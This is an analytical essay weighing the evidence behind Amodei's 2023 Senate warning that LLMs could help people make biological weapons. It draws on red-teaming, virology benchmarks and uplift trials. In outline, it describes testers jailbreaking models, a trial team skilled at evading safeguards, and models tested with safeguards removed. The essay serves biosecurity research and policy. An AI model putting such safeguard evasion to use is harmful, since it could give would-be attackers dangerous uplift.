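Bengio was the first to connect open models with biology. He had supported open-source software throughout his career and thought that only a tiny minority of it was dangerous. But releasing a dangerous system would make it available to "all the bad actors", and as systems improved, those people would need little computing power or expertise in biological weapons or hacking. Earlier in the hearing, he had explained that adapting a finished model to a new purpose cost far less than training one. He wanted the government to define "dangerous",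 because companies would interpret the word differently, and to keep updating the definition. Developers would then have to evaluate models carefully before releasing them. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, as they have for medicine, since a rich criminal could build something dangerous from university code.

Amodei said that he strongly shared Bengio's view, but he was more specific about current models. He thought small and medium-sized open models carried some risks, which their benefits might outweigh. He considered the risks of even the largest open models released so far "relatively limited", and was not sure that he objected to those models. But he warned that if companies kept releasing larger and larger models, they were going down "a very dangerous path." He said there might be ways to release a model with safeguards that were harder for users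 to remove. He considered this a much more difficult problem than protecting a model on a company's own computers, and thought that supporters of open release should have to solve it.

Amodei's argument depended on open models improving until they reached the level at which he expected frontier models to become dangerous. He was not saying that LLaMA could help someone carry out a biological attack in 2023. He also had a commercial interest in the question, because Anthropic sold access to a closed model while Meta gave its models away. That doesn't make him wrong, but nobody on the panel spoke for Meta or for developers who relied on open models, so the senators heard no expert challenge to his view.

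Russell agreed with the others and said that developers who publish a model that is "ripe for misuse" should start thinking about their own liability. He compared them to a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets. If a customer bought several pounds and made a bomb, he said, people would hold the company partly liable, even if a label advised customers not to keep more than three ounces in one place. Bengio had made a similar comparison when he quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

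Russell's uranium analogy rightly suggests that a warning label should not protect a company that could foresee a disaster. But it assumes that an LLM gives a would-be attacker something as important, and as hard to get elsewhere, as enriched uranium is for someone building a bomb. Amodei still had to show this, and in 2023 nobody had done so in public. The analogy also understates the danger in one way, because a shop can stop selling uranium and try to recover what it has sold, whereas people can copy a published model without limit.

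Russell recognised that this made his own recall proposal hard to enforce. In his written statement, he called policing the spread of software "essentially impossible" and suggested controlling the hardware instead, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Computers would check every program and run only those with proof that they were safe. At first, the proof could be a digital signature from an approved developer. He admitted that the change would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users.

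## The unpublished expert testing behind the warning

Bengio and Russell added little evidence about biology, so Amodei's forecast rested mainly on Anthropic's own tests. The company never published the details, but its short public account and a later statement by one of the testers describe the tests in outline. The testers found that an LLM of early 2023 could sometimes answer hard questions about biological weapons as well as an expert. They could not show that these answers would make an attack easier, because no control group attempted the same questions without the model.

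### How the experts tested the model

Anthropic described the work in a post on July 26, 2023, the day after the hearing. Over six months, it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed what its model knew. If that figure is the experts' combined working time, it equals about four weeks of full-time work for one person. That is a long time to question a chatbot, but probably less than the senators imagined when Amodei called the work "an intensive study."

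The work began with threat models, which describe how someone might cause harm and what they would need to know. Anthropic and the experts decided which information was dangerous and how an attacker would combine it. They also decided how accurate the model's answers had to be, and how often, to be dangerous. This was sensible because an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information, so a single frightening answer is weak evidence of danger.

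The experts then questioned the model through a private interface, without the monitoring and enforcement that Anthropic applied to its public product. They also learned to jailbreak the model, getting it to answer questions it had been trained to refuse. The version they tested therefore probably still had some safeguards, and the results may understate what it could do without them. But the experts knew far better than most people what to ask.

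Anthropic reported that the model could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level." This was infrequent in most of the areas the company studied but frequent in others. Anthropic didn't name the areas or give any percentages. It concluded that LLMs without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with using the internet alone, and could let an attacker do things that would otherwise be impossible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast."

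Amodei warned the senators about models letting people do what they otherwise could not, which would increase the number of capable attackers. A model that only saves time for people who would have succeeded anyway leaves that number the same, although some people who would have given up may now finish. Anthropic did not give separate estimates for the two effects.

The post was also the main public evidence that safeguards worked. Anthropic wrote that straightforward changes in training had meaningfully reduced harmful answers. It had also added filters that made it harder to collect the long chain of expert-level information an attacker would need. Both measures were already in its public model. Anthropic again gave no figures, so readers could not tell whether the safeguards stopped half of the dangerous answers or nearly all.

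### What Gryphon Scientific reported

Anthropic's post did not name the experts. In November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified them as staff of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm that Anthropic had hired. Anthropic declined to tell Semafor anything more about the findings.

The fullest account came a few weeks later from Gryphon's executive chair, who took part in Senator Chuck Schumer's December 6 forum on AI risk. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, explained that Anthropic had originally approached the firm to red-team its models. Gryphon staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity wrote several dozen questions covering the stages of an attack, focusing on the points where a lack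 of knowledge would hold someone back.

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so the testers asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some of the critical ones nearly always.

"At least sometimes" is an easy standard to meet when there are ten attempts. A model with a 20 percent chance of answering a question correctly each time will get at least one right answer in ten attempts about 89 percent of the time, so a model that is usually wrong could still pass on almost every question. A novice, unlike an expert, may not know which of the ten answers to believe. If a novice needed five such answers and accepted the first one each time, all five would be right about once in 3,000 tries. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer helps only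 if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake.

The questions that the models answered correctly nearly every time are therefore more worrying than the longer list they only sometimes got right. Casagrande didn't reveal how many questions they answered so reliably. He acknowledged that the 2023 models might make too many errors to support a scientific project with many steps, which fits Amodei's description of their help as incomplete and unreliable. Gryphon also tested earlier versions of the model, which did significantly worse. That result matters mainly for the forecast's dates.

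One of Gryphon's testers, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, found that the models could help with common laboratory problems at the level of someone with similar training. Amodei had told Patel that he was thinking of this kind of help, and the finding is some evidence that LLMs can supply knowledge people usually gain through practice. But the tester was judging written advice, and nobody tested whether that advice helped a beginner in the lab.

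Casagrande also thought the models could help experienced scientists with parts of the process outside their own training. This could increase the number of attackers in a different way from the one people usually imagine, in which a chatbot teaches an amateur everything. A trained biologist with a few gaps needs much less help from a model than an amateur does and is better able to notice its mistakes.

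Casagrande's results may not all describe Claude, because he wrote about frontier LLMs in general, and by December his firm had worked with several developers. But he introduced the questions as the work Anthropic had asked for, so they very probably come from the study Amodei described to the senators.

### What stayed private

Neither Anthropic nor Casagrande published the questions, the score for each one or the full threat models. Anthropic also did not disclose what level of accuracy it would have considered dangerous. Without that, words such as "sometimes" and "frequently" are hard to interpret. A model that is right 30 percent of the time might be a serious danger at a step where mistakes are obvious and quick to fix, but useless at one where a mistake ruins months of work.

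Amodei wrote that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting," but he didn't name any of them. If they included specialists in biological weapons, their reaction carries some weight, because such people are used to alarming claims. But they heard about the results from Anthropic itself, and their reaction doesn't show that they checked them.

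Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were "highly sensitive," which is believable. An attacker could use a list of the hardest steps in making a weapon to decide where to concentrate, and a list of the questions a chatbot answered well to decide what to ask. Even a censored version might be risky. In a second project for Anthropic, Gryphon asked more than 20 biosecurity experts which kinds of misuse worried them, and one was using an LLM to reconstruct information redacted from sensitive scientific documents.

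But the danger of the details doesn't explain why Anthropic published so little else. In December, Casagrande gave the approximate number of questions and the minimum number of attempts. Anthropic could have done the same in July and added the number of experts and the overall error rate. None of these figures would help anyone make a weapon. A high score might encourage a would-be attacker to try a chatbot, but so might Amodei's warning to the Senate that chatbots were becoming useful for such attacks.

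### The missing comparison with a search engine

The day after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic's post listed comparing its model with a search engine as "a very important experiment" for the future, to be repeated as models improved. His remark about Google and textbooks had suggested that the company had already made this comparison.

The two statements are compatible. Experts with decades of experience in a field know a lot about what its textbooks leave out, and they could have recognised an unusual answer. But they may underestimate what a patient beginner can find with a search engine, especially if they have never needed to look for it themselves. Amodei was reporting their informed judgement, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

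*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (June 2023), a survey of the risks written outside Anthropic, left open whether LLMs were better than search engines at teaching subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. But it gave a good reason to expect that they would become better. An LLM can point out something the user did not know to ask about, while a search engine mostly returns what people ask for. A list of questions written by experts cannot test this advantage, because the experts have already decided what to ask.

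Casagrande wrote that his firm's red teaming alone could not establish whether the knowledge was "enabling by itself", or whether an LLM was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. These are separate questions. An attacker might learn something from a model that no library has and still fail for lack of skill or equipment. Another might lack only knowledge that is already available in a library.

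He added that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to settle either question, although a small trial with RAND had produced preliminary results. He was still, in his words, "surprised and dismayed" by how much the models already knew, and he thought developers should act before the next generation of models arrived. His firm sold testing, so he had a commercial interest in more of it, but that makes his admissions about what the study could not show more credible.

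In September 2023, two months after the hearing, Anthropic described current models more modestly when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that tied stricter protections to more dangerous models. The policy placed Claude at the second level of a new scale. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities, but the information they provide is "not yet useful." It might not be useful because it is too unreliable or because a search engine could also provide it.

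Amodei's testimony fits this definition if Claude's rarer knowledge was too unreliable to use. "Not yet useful" is harder to reconcile with the company's July statement that LLMs could speed up attackers and let them do new things, even if the effects were small. The difference matters little for a forecast about 2025 and 2026, but it suggests that Anthropic had seen the beginning of a trend in its tests rather than a model that was already dangerous. Amodei had told the senators much the same when he spoke of "the first nascent signs of danger."

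### The objection that nobody could check

1a3orn, an anonymous blogger on science and technology, criticized the secrecy in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from late 2023. The essay follows up every source on biological risk in a GovAI paper about whether developers should release powerful models openly. It ranks Anthropic's statements as the best evidence among these sources, but objects that the statements rest on data "no one outside of Anthropic can even see."

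That is slightly too strong, since Gryphon and the people at the briefings had seen some of it. But the public had not, and 1a3orn listed reasonable questions that the public could not answer, such as how large a "small" effect was, whether the model would still have helped someone who had textbooks and scientific journals as well as the internet, and whether the experts had spent another 150 hours trying to find the same information online. 1a3orn accepted that Anthropic's conclusions were more than zero evidence, but thought them a poor basis for law, much like the word of an acquaintance who seems smart.

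An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, agreed in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* that the published papers did not show an increase in risk from current LLMs. But the employee said that people in the field often have evidence that would be dangerous to share, and that outsiders should allow for this when they judge what the field's experts believe. The employee also conceded that somebody who misreads a secret example is still wrong, and that secrecy makes the mistake harder to find.

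1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information must meet a higher standard than usual. In 1a3orn's view, it should set out its public reasoning very clearly, explain what would prove it wrong, and pay trusted critics to work with it on the evidence. This standard seems right, and Anthropic only partly met it. Its forecast had a date, which made it easier to test than most warnings. But the company didn't describe a result that would have changed its mind, and there is no sign in its post that it had invited a sceptic to examine the findings.

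Amodei offered to share more details with any interested senator in a private briefing, and Blumenthal mentioned at the hearing that he and Amodei had talked about how Anthropic did its testing. A briefing can expose a weak study if the listeners know enough to ask about control groups and error rates. But they can't repeat the tests, and voters don't learn what they asked.

Anthropic was also trying out a process for AI laboratories to tell each other about dangers and safeguards. When Blumenthal asked about a duty to report failures, Amodei said that this process was "less about reporting to the public, more about making the other companies aware." Other laboratories could run similar tests on their own frontier models. Because they had little to gain by finding their own products dangerous, their agreement would have been fairly good support for Anthropic's claim, though weaker support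 for the public, which had to trust all the laboratories.

The best answer to 1a3orn's objection was independent testing. Amodei wrote that outside organisations and government could naturally take the lead, and Anthropic's post called for new, impartial testers who could protect sensitive information. They could have confirmed or rejected the findings without publishing the questions. In July 2023, independent testing was mostly a proposal. Gryphon was a separate company with expertise, but Anthropic was its client.

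Independent testers would also have needed to agree on what to look for. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) found that the few published studies of LLMs and biosecurity tested for different risks and made different assumptions about which threats mattered. Neither the American nor the British government had released a standard method. Anthropic's threat models might have been a useful starting point for a standard method, which is another drawback of keeping them private.

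### Expert testers or graduate students

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal praised Anthropic for having world-class experts do this work over many months. He said Amodei might have told him about another company that "basically used graduate students to do the same task", and called the difference between the two enormous. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, neither man named the company.

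Amodei didn't want to criticise anyone, because all the companies were still working out how to test their models. But he called the case an object lesson in how a company with good intentions can believe in a test and later discover that it was misleading. In biology, he said, the key had been to find world experts and "to zero in on a few things." Blumenthal thought the example showed why voluntary promises were not enough, since companies racing for profit can cut corners.

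Amodei was right that some of the testing requires experts. Only someone who knows the correct answer can tell when a model has invented one, and a less qualified tester may be impressed by confident nonsense or miss an unusually dangerous answer. But expertise is a disadvantage in testing whether a model would help a beginner, because experts ask better questions and spot errors that a beginner would follow. Graduate students, or people with no scientific training, are closer to the people Amodei feared AI would empower. A good study would have beginners use the model and experts grade the results.

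### The classroom exercise at MIT

The MIT exercise that Bengio and Russell cited was the nearest public equivalent to Anthropic's study. Neither had a control group, but in the MIT exercise beginners questioned the chatbots, and a team that included biosecurity specialists interpreted what they had learned.

In most other ways, the exercise was much weaker. The groups had only an hour, and Soice and colleagues did not keep detailed records or repeat each question. Each group shared one computer and could ask GPT-4 only 25 questions, although the group could also use other chatbots. Because the students used ordinary public products, the exercise did provide some evidence about the safeguards of the time. Two groups occasionally had to get around a refusal, and the third met none.

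The paper's abstract is more alarming than its findings. In it, Soice and colleagues predict that LLMs will give many people access to agents capable of causing a pandemic as soon as scientists credibly identify them. They later accept that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, and certainly not in an hour. They attribute this mostly to how little the public knew about which agents could cause one. But in one case the chatbots had left out an important technical requirement, which the specialists noticed but a student relying on the chatbots might have missed.

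Outsiders could examine the paper, but they had no way to test the questions from Anthropic's study. 1a3orn tried a few ordinary web searches and concluded that most of the alarming information in the paper was easy to find without a chatbot. This was a rough check by someone who had already read the paper and knew what to look for, so it doesn't show what the students would have found on their own. Still, 1a3orn had identified the paper's main weakness within months.

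Soice and colleagues thought it acceptable to publish their results because the agents the chatbots suggested were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone deliberately released them. That judgement also limits how worrying the results were. Anthropic's testers may have found something more dangerous, which would be a good reason to keep it secret, but the public had to rely on the company's word.

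## The extrapolation to 2025 and 2026

In 2023 nobody could test the models of 2025 or 2026, so Amodei relied on what he called a straightforward extrapolation from systems that filled in difficult steps "incompletely and unreliably" to systems that might fill in "all the missing pieces". He supported it in his written testimony with figures for how fast the inputs to AI were growing. More direct evidence, a comparison between the models of 2023 and earlier ones, did not become public until Casagrande described it in December.

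### What the growth figures imply

Amodei wrote that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

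He did not multiply the rates himself. Doubling every two years means growing about 1.4 times a year, so his lowest figures give 2 × 1.4 × 2, or about 5.7 times a year. His highest give 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times. This compounds to between 32 and 400 times over two years, and between 181 and 8,000 times over three. Even the lowest of these is very large, but the range is wide, with the top of the three-year range 44 times the bottom.

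These numbers measure the inputs to a model. To predict when models would reach a dangerous level of a particular skill, Amodei also needed to know how much that skill improves as the inputs grow and what level is dangerous. Suppose a model gets 30 percent of some set of questions wrong. If every tenfold increase in inputs halves its errors, three years of growth at Amodei's rates will leave it wrong 2 to 6 percent of the time. If every tenfold increase removes only a fifth of its errors, the same growth will leave it wrong 13 to 18 percent of the time. An attacker might be able to rely on the first model but not the second. Some skills may also improve more slowly than others, especially those that people rarely write about.

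Amodei relied mostly on experience to fill this gap. At OpenAI in 2018, he had been one of the first researchers to document that AI improved smoothly and rapidly, and he had since seen the trend continue many times. He reminded the senators that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke, which chatbots now did frequently. The example is a fair warning against assuming that a model's current failures will last, but he chose it after AI had already succeeded. A better test of his method would have been to list in 2021 what AI could not yet do, then count in 2023 how many of those things it had learned.

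### The comparison with earlier models

Casagrande described evidence about biology itself. His firm worked with developers to test versions of the models that simulated their performance several months or a year before the study. The test involved more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times, and the earlier versions did significantly worse.

So many repetitions remove most of the effect of chance. If a model is right half the time, ten attempts at a question can easily produce three or seven correct answers. After 10,000 attempts, its score will almost always be within two percentage points of 50%. Even if the testers divided the 10,000 attempts among all the questions, chance would usually shift the score for each by less than four points. The improvement was therefore very probably real. But a dozen or so questions are a small sample of what an attacker would need to know, and repeating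 them doesn't make the sample larger.

Casagrande thought the original study had happened "at a unique time." A year earlier, he wrote, his team would probably have concluded that the risk was low, because LLMs did not yet understand scientific concepts. A year later, models that could truly help with misuse might already be available. He thought existing models made too many mistakes to support a plan with many scientific steps, but he expected this to change with the models of 2024 unless somebody prevented it. This timeline was shorter than Amodei's. Casagrande published no scores for the old or new versions.

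A year-long trend is good evidence that the next model will do better on similar questions, but poor evidence of how much better. Suppose a model's score rises from 20 to 40 percent in a year. Three more years of 20-point gains would bring it to 100 percent, but if it instead keeps correcting a quarter of its remaining errors each year, as it did in the first, it will reach only about 75 percent. Both patterns fit the scores so far. Progress may also slow because models learn to answer the easiest questions first. The scores measure only how well a model answers questions, so even a long trend cannot establish when a beginner would be able to use the answers.

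### Why reliability matters so much

If a model has to give correct advice at each of ten independent steps in a project, and is right 70 percent of the time at each step, all ten pieces of advice will be correct about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy, the figure is about 60 percent. A modest improvement at each step therefore makes the model about 21 times as likely to get the whole project right. This is how Amodei could consider the models of 2023 a small danger and still worry about the ones that would follow in two or three years.

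The example is too simple in several ways. In a real project, the model's errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the project may give bad advice about much of it, while one that understands it may get nearly everything right. At the extreme, if the model got either all ten steps right or all ten wrong, 70 percent accuracy would mean a 70 percent chance of complete success instead of 3 percent. People can also check an answer and ask again. Someone who recognised every wrong answer and had one more independent try at each would raise the model's accuracy from 70 to 91 percent per step, and the chance of ten correct answers to about 39 percent. Some mistakes hardly matter, while others ruin the work. An unskilled person can also fail with correct advice.

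Asking again helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, suggests that this was still a problem in September 2026. Expert testers found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. Casagrande therefore seems to have been too optimistic about how soon mistakes would stop mattering, at least for beginners.

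### How models did on virology questions

The best public check on the trend is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation recruited virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience, and 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

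This is much closer to what Amodei meant by missing pieces than a biology exam is, because those pieces included knowing why a procedure has failed. The web-search check also partly addresses the comparison that Anthropic had not yet made in 2023.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent, even though SecureBio gave them questions in their own areas of expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts taking tests of this type had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues.

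The experts' score is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80 percent of the time will get the whole question right only about 21 percent of the time, if the judgements are independent. Experts could therefore know the subject well and still score 22 percent, and a model could score more than twice as high without knowing twice as much. To score 58 percent on questions with seven statements, the model would have to judge about 92 or 93 percent of the statements correctly.

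Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 percent. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists on the questions that matched their expertise. SecureBio (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0 percent, higher than every expert who had taken the test. It was the second model to beat every expert, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, scored about 54 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

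In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 59 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, using an updated version of the test. Differences this small mean little, since Mythos 5 scored four points above another Claude model, Opus 5, on the updated version and three points below it on the old one.

Claude had overtaken the experts well before then. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that it went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. Anthropic called the people who set that baseline "world-class experts", which is generous, since SecureBio required only one year of graduate-level research from the virologists it recruited. Still, the speed of Claude's improvement fits Amodei's expectation that models would improve quickly at this kind of task.

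The scores rose much more slowly than the inputs he described in his testimony. Between the Claude of October 2024 and Mythos 5.1, errors on the VCT fell from 66 to 42 percent of the questions, a drop of a little more than a third. If inputs grew by 32 to 400 times in those two years, as his figures imply, each tenfold increase removed roughly a sixth to a quarter of the errors. This estimate is rough because his growth rates may not have lasted and the test changed slightly. Some of the remaining errors may not be errors, since SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Still, the estimate shows why a huge increase in computing power need not make a model reliable within two or three years.

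Other tests support the same conclusion. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI found in June 2025 that models had gone from below expert level on most public biology benchmarks in early 2023 to clearly above it. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test covers rare specialist knowledge and requires written rather than multiple-choice answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent on it, while biologists with doctorates averaged below 14 percent. SecureBio later published a dashboard of results covering more than three years of models from nine companies, and concluded that biological capabilities were still rising.

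Open-weight models did nearly as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 of them in November on a revised VCT, using only the 107 questions without images. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, against 21.1 percent for experts. These scores aren't exactly comparable with those on the full test, but they show that expert-level answers were no longer available only from companies that could monitor their users.

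### What questions leave out

These tests mainly address the first of the three claims in Amodei's forecast, that models would supply the missing knowledge, and they partly support it. By mid-2026, the best models answered difficult practical questions better than any virologist who had taken the VCT, and some of those questions concerned knowledge that people usually pick up from colleagues. But the models still got more than 40 percent of the questions wrong under the strict marking. SecureBio also sensibly left out some material it considered too hazardous, so the test may not cover the gaps that worried Amodei most.

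A second SecureBio test reduces this problem. It covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because of their potential for misuse. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48 and 61 percent, while the median expert scored below 31 percent. But good answers to a hundred questions can't show that a model has all the knowledge an attack would require.

The tests provide very little evidence about whether more people could carry out an attack. Virologists wrote the questions, so each one contains a clear description of the problem and the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details to mention, or may not realise that an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio partly accepts this objection, but replies that ordinary tutorials and the same AI models can help a beginner reach the point where expert advice becomes necessary. That is plausible,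 though the VCT doesn't test it. The scores also don't show how well safeguards work. Anthropic took several of its scores on biological tests from an earlier version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would have hidden the model's knowledge.

The most important criticism is that the tests omit laboratory work. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that question tests miss the physical skill people acquire by doing experiments and the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. They see low scores as a good sign that a model adds little danger, but high scores as ambiguous. They considered the VCT more informative than the other common tests, but still did not think the evidence in June 2025 strongly supported the idea that LLMs could enable amateurs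 to make biological weapons.

Ho and Berg also thought that sceptics might exaggerate the importance of physical skill, because not all tacit knowledge is physical and expert virologists did not seem to rank manual technique far above other obstacles. Many people also already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg therefore found the danger plausible enough to justify precautions, but wanted experiments in which people did physical work. Anthropic likewise distinguished between answering multiple-choice questions about virology and helping someone in a lab.

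Even professional virologists had not yet turned the models' knowledge into laboratory results. After building the VCT, SecureBio asked some of the participants whether an LLM that did well on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all of those asked said they did not currently use LLMs in their work.

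## Experiments comparing people with and without AI help

In July 2023, Anthropic had not yet compared its model with a search engine. Several groups have since made such comparisons in uplift trials. People using recent models have written much better plans and answers than the control groups. The largest laboratory trial found no clear difference in how many novices finished the work with and without AI help.

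### Two early trials of planning on paper

RAND ran one of the first trials in the summer of 2023, at about the time Amodei testified, with help from Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three played groups, such as a doomsday cult, planning a biological attack. In each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an LLM. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Most teams included someone who knew biology and someone who knew LLMs, so the trial did not test complete beginners.

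Four experts in biology and four in security scored the written plans from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. The overall score, called viability, was the square root of the biological score multiplied by the operational score. This gives an uneven plan a lower score than a balanced plan with the same average. A plan with two scores of 3 gets 3 overall, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2.

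| Average score | Internet only | Internet and LLM | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Overall viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the LLMs had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and the p-values here are all well above that. No team, with or without an LLM, produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

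Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for overall viability, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with an LLM. The choice of team members seems to have mattered more than the LLM. RAND added two teams with little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. A third extra team, skilled at getting around safeguards, came first. But fewer experts scored its plan, using an easier procedure, and Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers.

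The teams used models with safeguards on. One LLM refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and their plans scored slightly lower on average. The trial therefore gives little evidence of what either model could have done without safeguards, and it can't test Amodei's forecast about later models. Mouton and colleagues did not try to measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

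Casagrande had described the result differently in December 2023, a month before RAND published it. He told Senator Schumer's forum that teams with an LLM had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", but that the scientific side was not significantly different. In the published report, the operational advantage is 0.31 points and could easily be due to chance. Teams using the more successful of the two LLMs scored 0.88 points higher than the control teams, but even that difference has a p-value of 0.14. Adding the three extra teams reduces the average advantage to about 0.23 points. The published figures are better evidence than Casagrande's account, which he called preliminary and which may have relied on earlier scores or a different comparison. He also warned that there were few teams.

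OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger but shorter trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks about different stages of making and using a weapon, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon wrote the tasks, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

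GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. It raised their completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. It saved neither group any time. OpenAI described the gains as "at most a mild uplift" and found none of the differences statistically significant.

That last finding depends on the choice of statistical method. On average, one in 20 comparisons with no real effect will pass the usual significance test by chance. OpenAI therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. It conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. As Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, critics objected that the correction had turned a positive result into a negative one.

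The critics had a point, because such corrections protect researchers against false alarms, but in a warning system a missed danger may do far more harm, as OpenAI acknowledged. GPT-4 probably helped the biologists a little. It is harder to tell whether it helped them more than the students because they knew more, since OpenAI gave the biologists a version that did not refuse dangerous questions and gave the students the ordinary one.

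Walsh also thought RAND and OpenAI both claimed too much. RAND tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI whether they could find information, so neither could draw conclusions about the risk of an actual attack. OpenAI's scoring also gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones, however accurate. This is realistic, but it leaves out some of what participants knew and makes partial help from a model difficult to see.

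Participants in OpenAI's study found dangerous information on the internet more easily than OpenAI had expected, including advice on what to do when a procedure goes wrong. OpenAI concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be holding people back than a lack of information. If so, a model that supplies missing knowledge removes a smaller barrier than Amodei suggested when he told the senators that some steps couldn't be found on Google.

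Gryphon had now helped with Anthropic's red teaming and with the trials by RAND and OpenAI, and Casagrande co-authored OpenAI's study. Gryphon's experience made it an obvious choice, but its involvement in all three studies meant they were not independent of one another.

### Later trials with stronger models

In September 2025, Anthropic described trials with a much clearer result. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps. People with a Claude 4 model, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

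This experiment makes the comparison with a search engine that Anthropic had promised in 2023, and it supports Amodei's claim that models would supply missing knowledge. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and its post does not give the number of participants. The experiment shows that a model without safeguards could help, as his claim about safeguards requires, but nobody did the same task with the safeguards on.

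Stronger models probably explain much of the contrast with RAND's result, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's teams had to get past refusals and plan a whole attack, while Anthropic's participants faced no safeguards and planned only how to acquire a weapon. No one has repeated the 2023 trial with newer models and everything else unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the models.

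Anthropic later tested biologists with doctorates. Those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In results Anthropic reported in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 64 percent with a model and 37 percent without. But even the best plans were not fully workable. These trials also tested how much AI helps people who are already skilled, whereas Amodei worried mainly about beginners.

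The best evidence on how LLMs affect novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico") comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which the AI company Scale published in February 2026. Novices with LLMs and novices with only the internet attempted eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.2 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. They achieved these results even though the models had safeguards.

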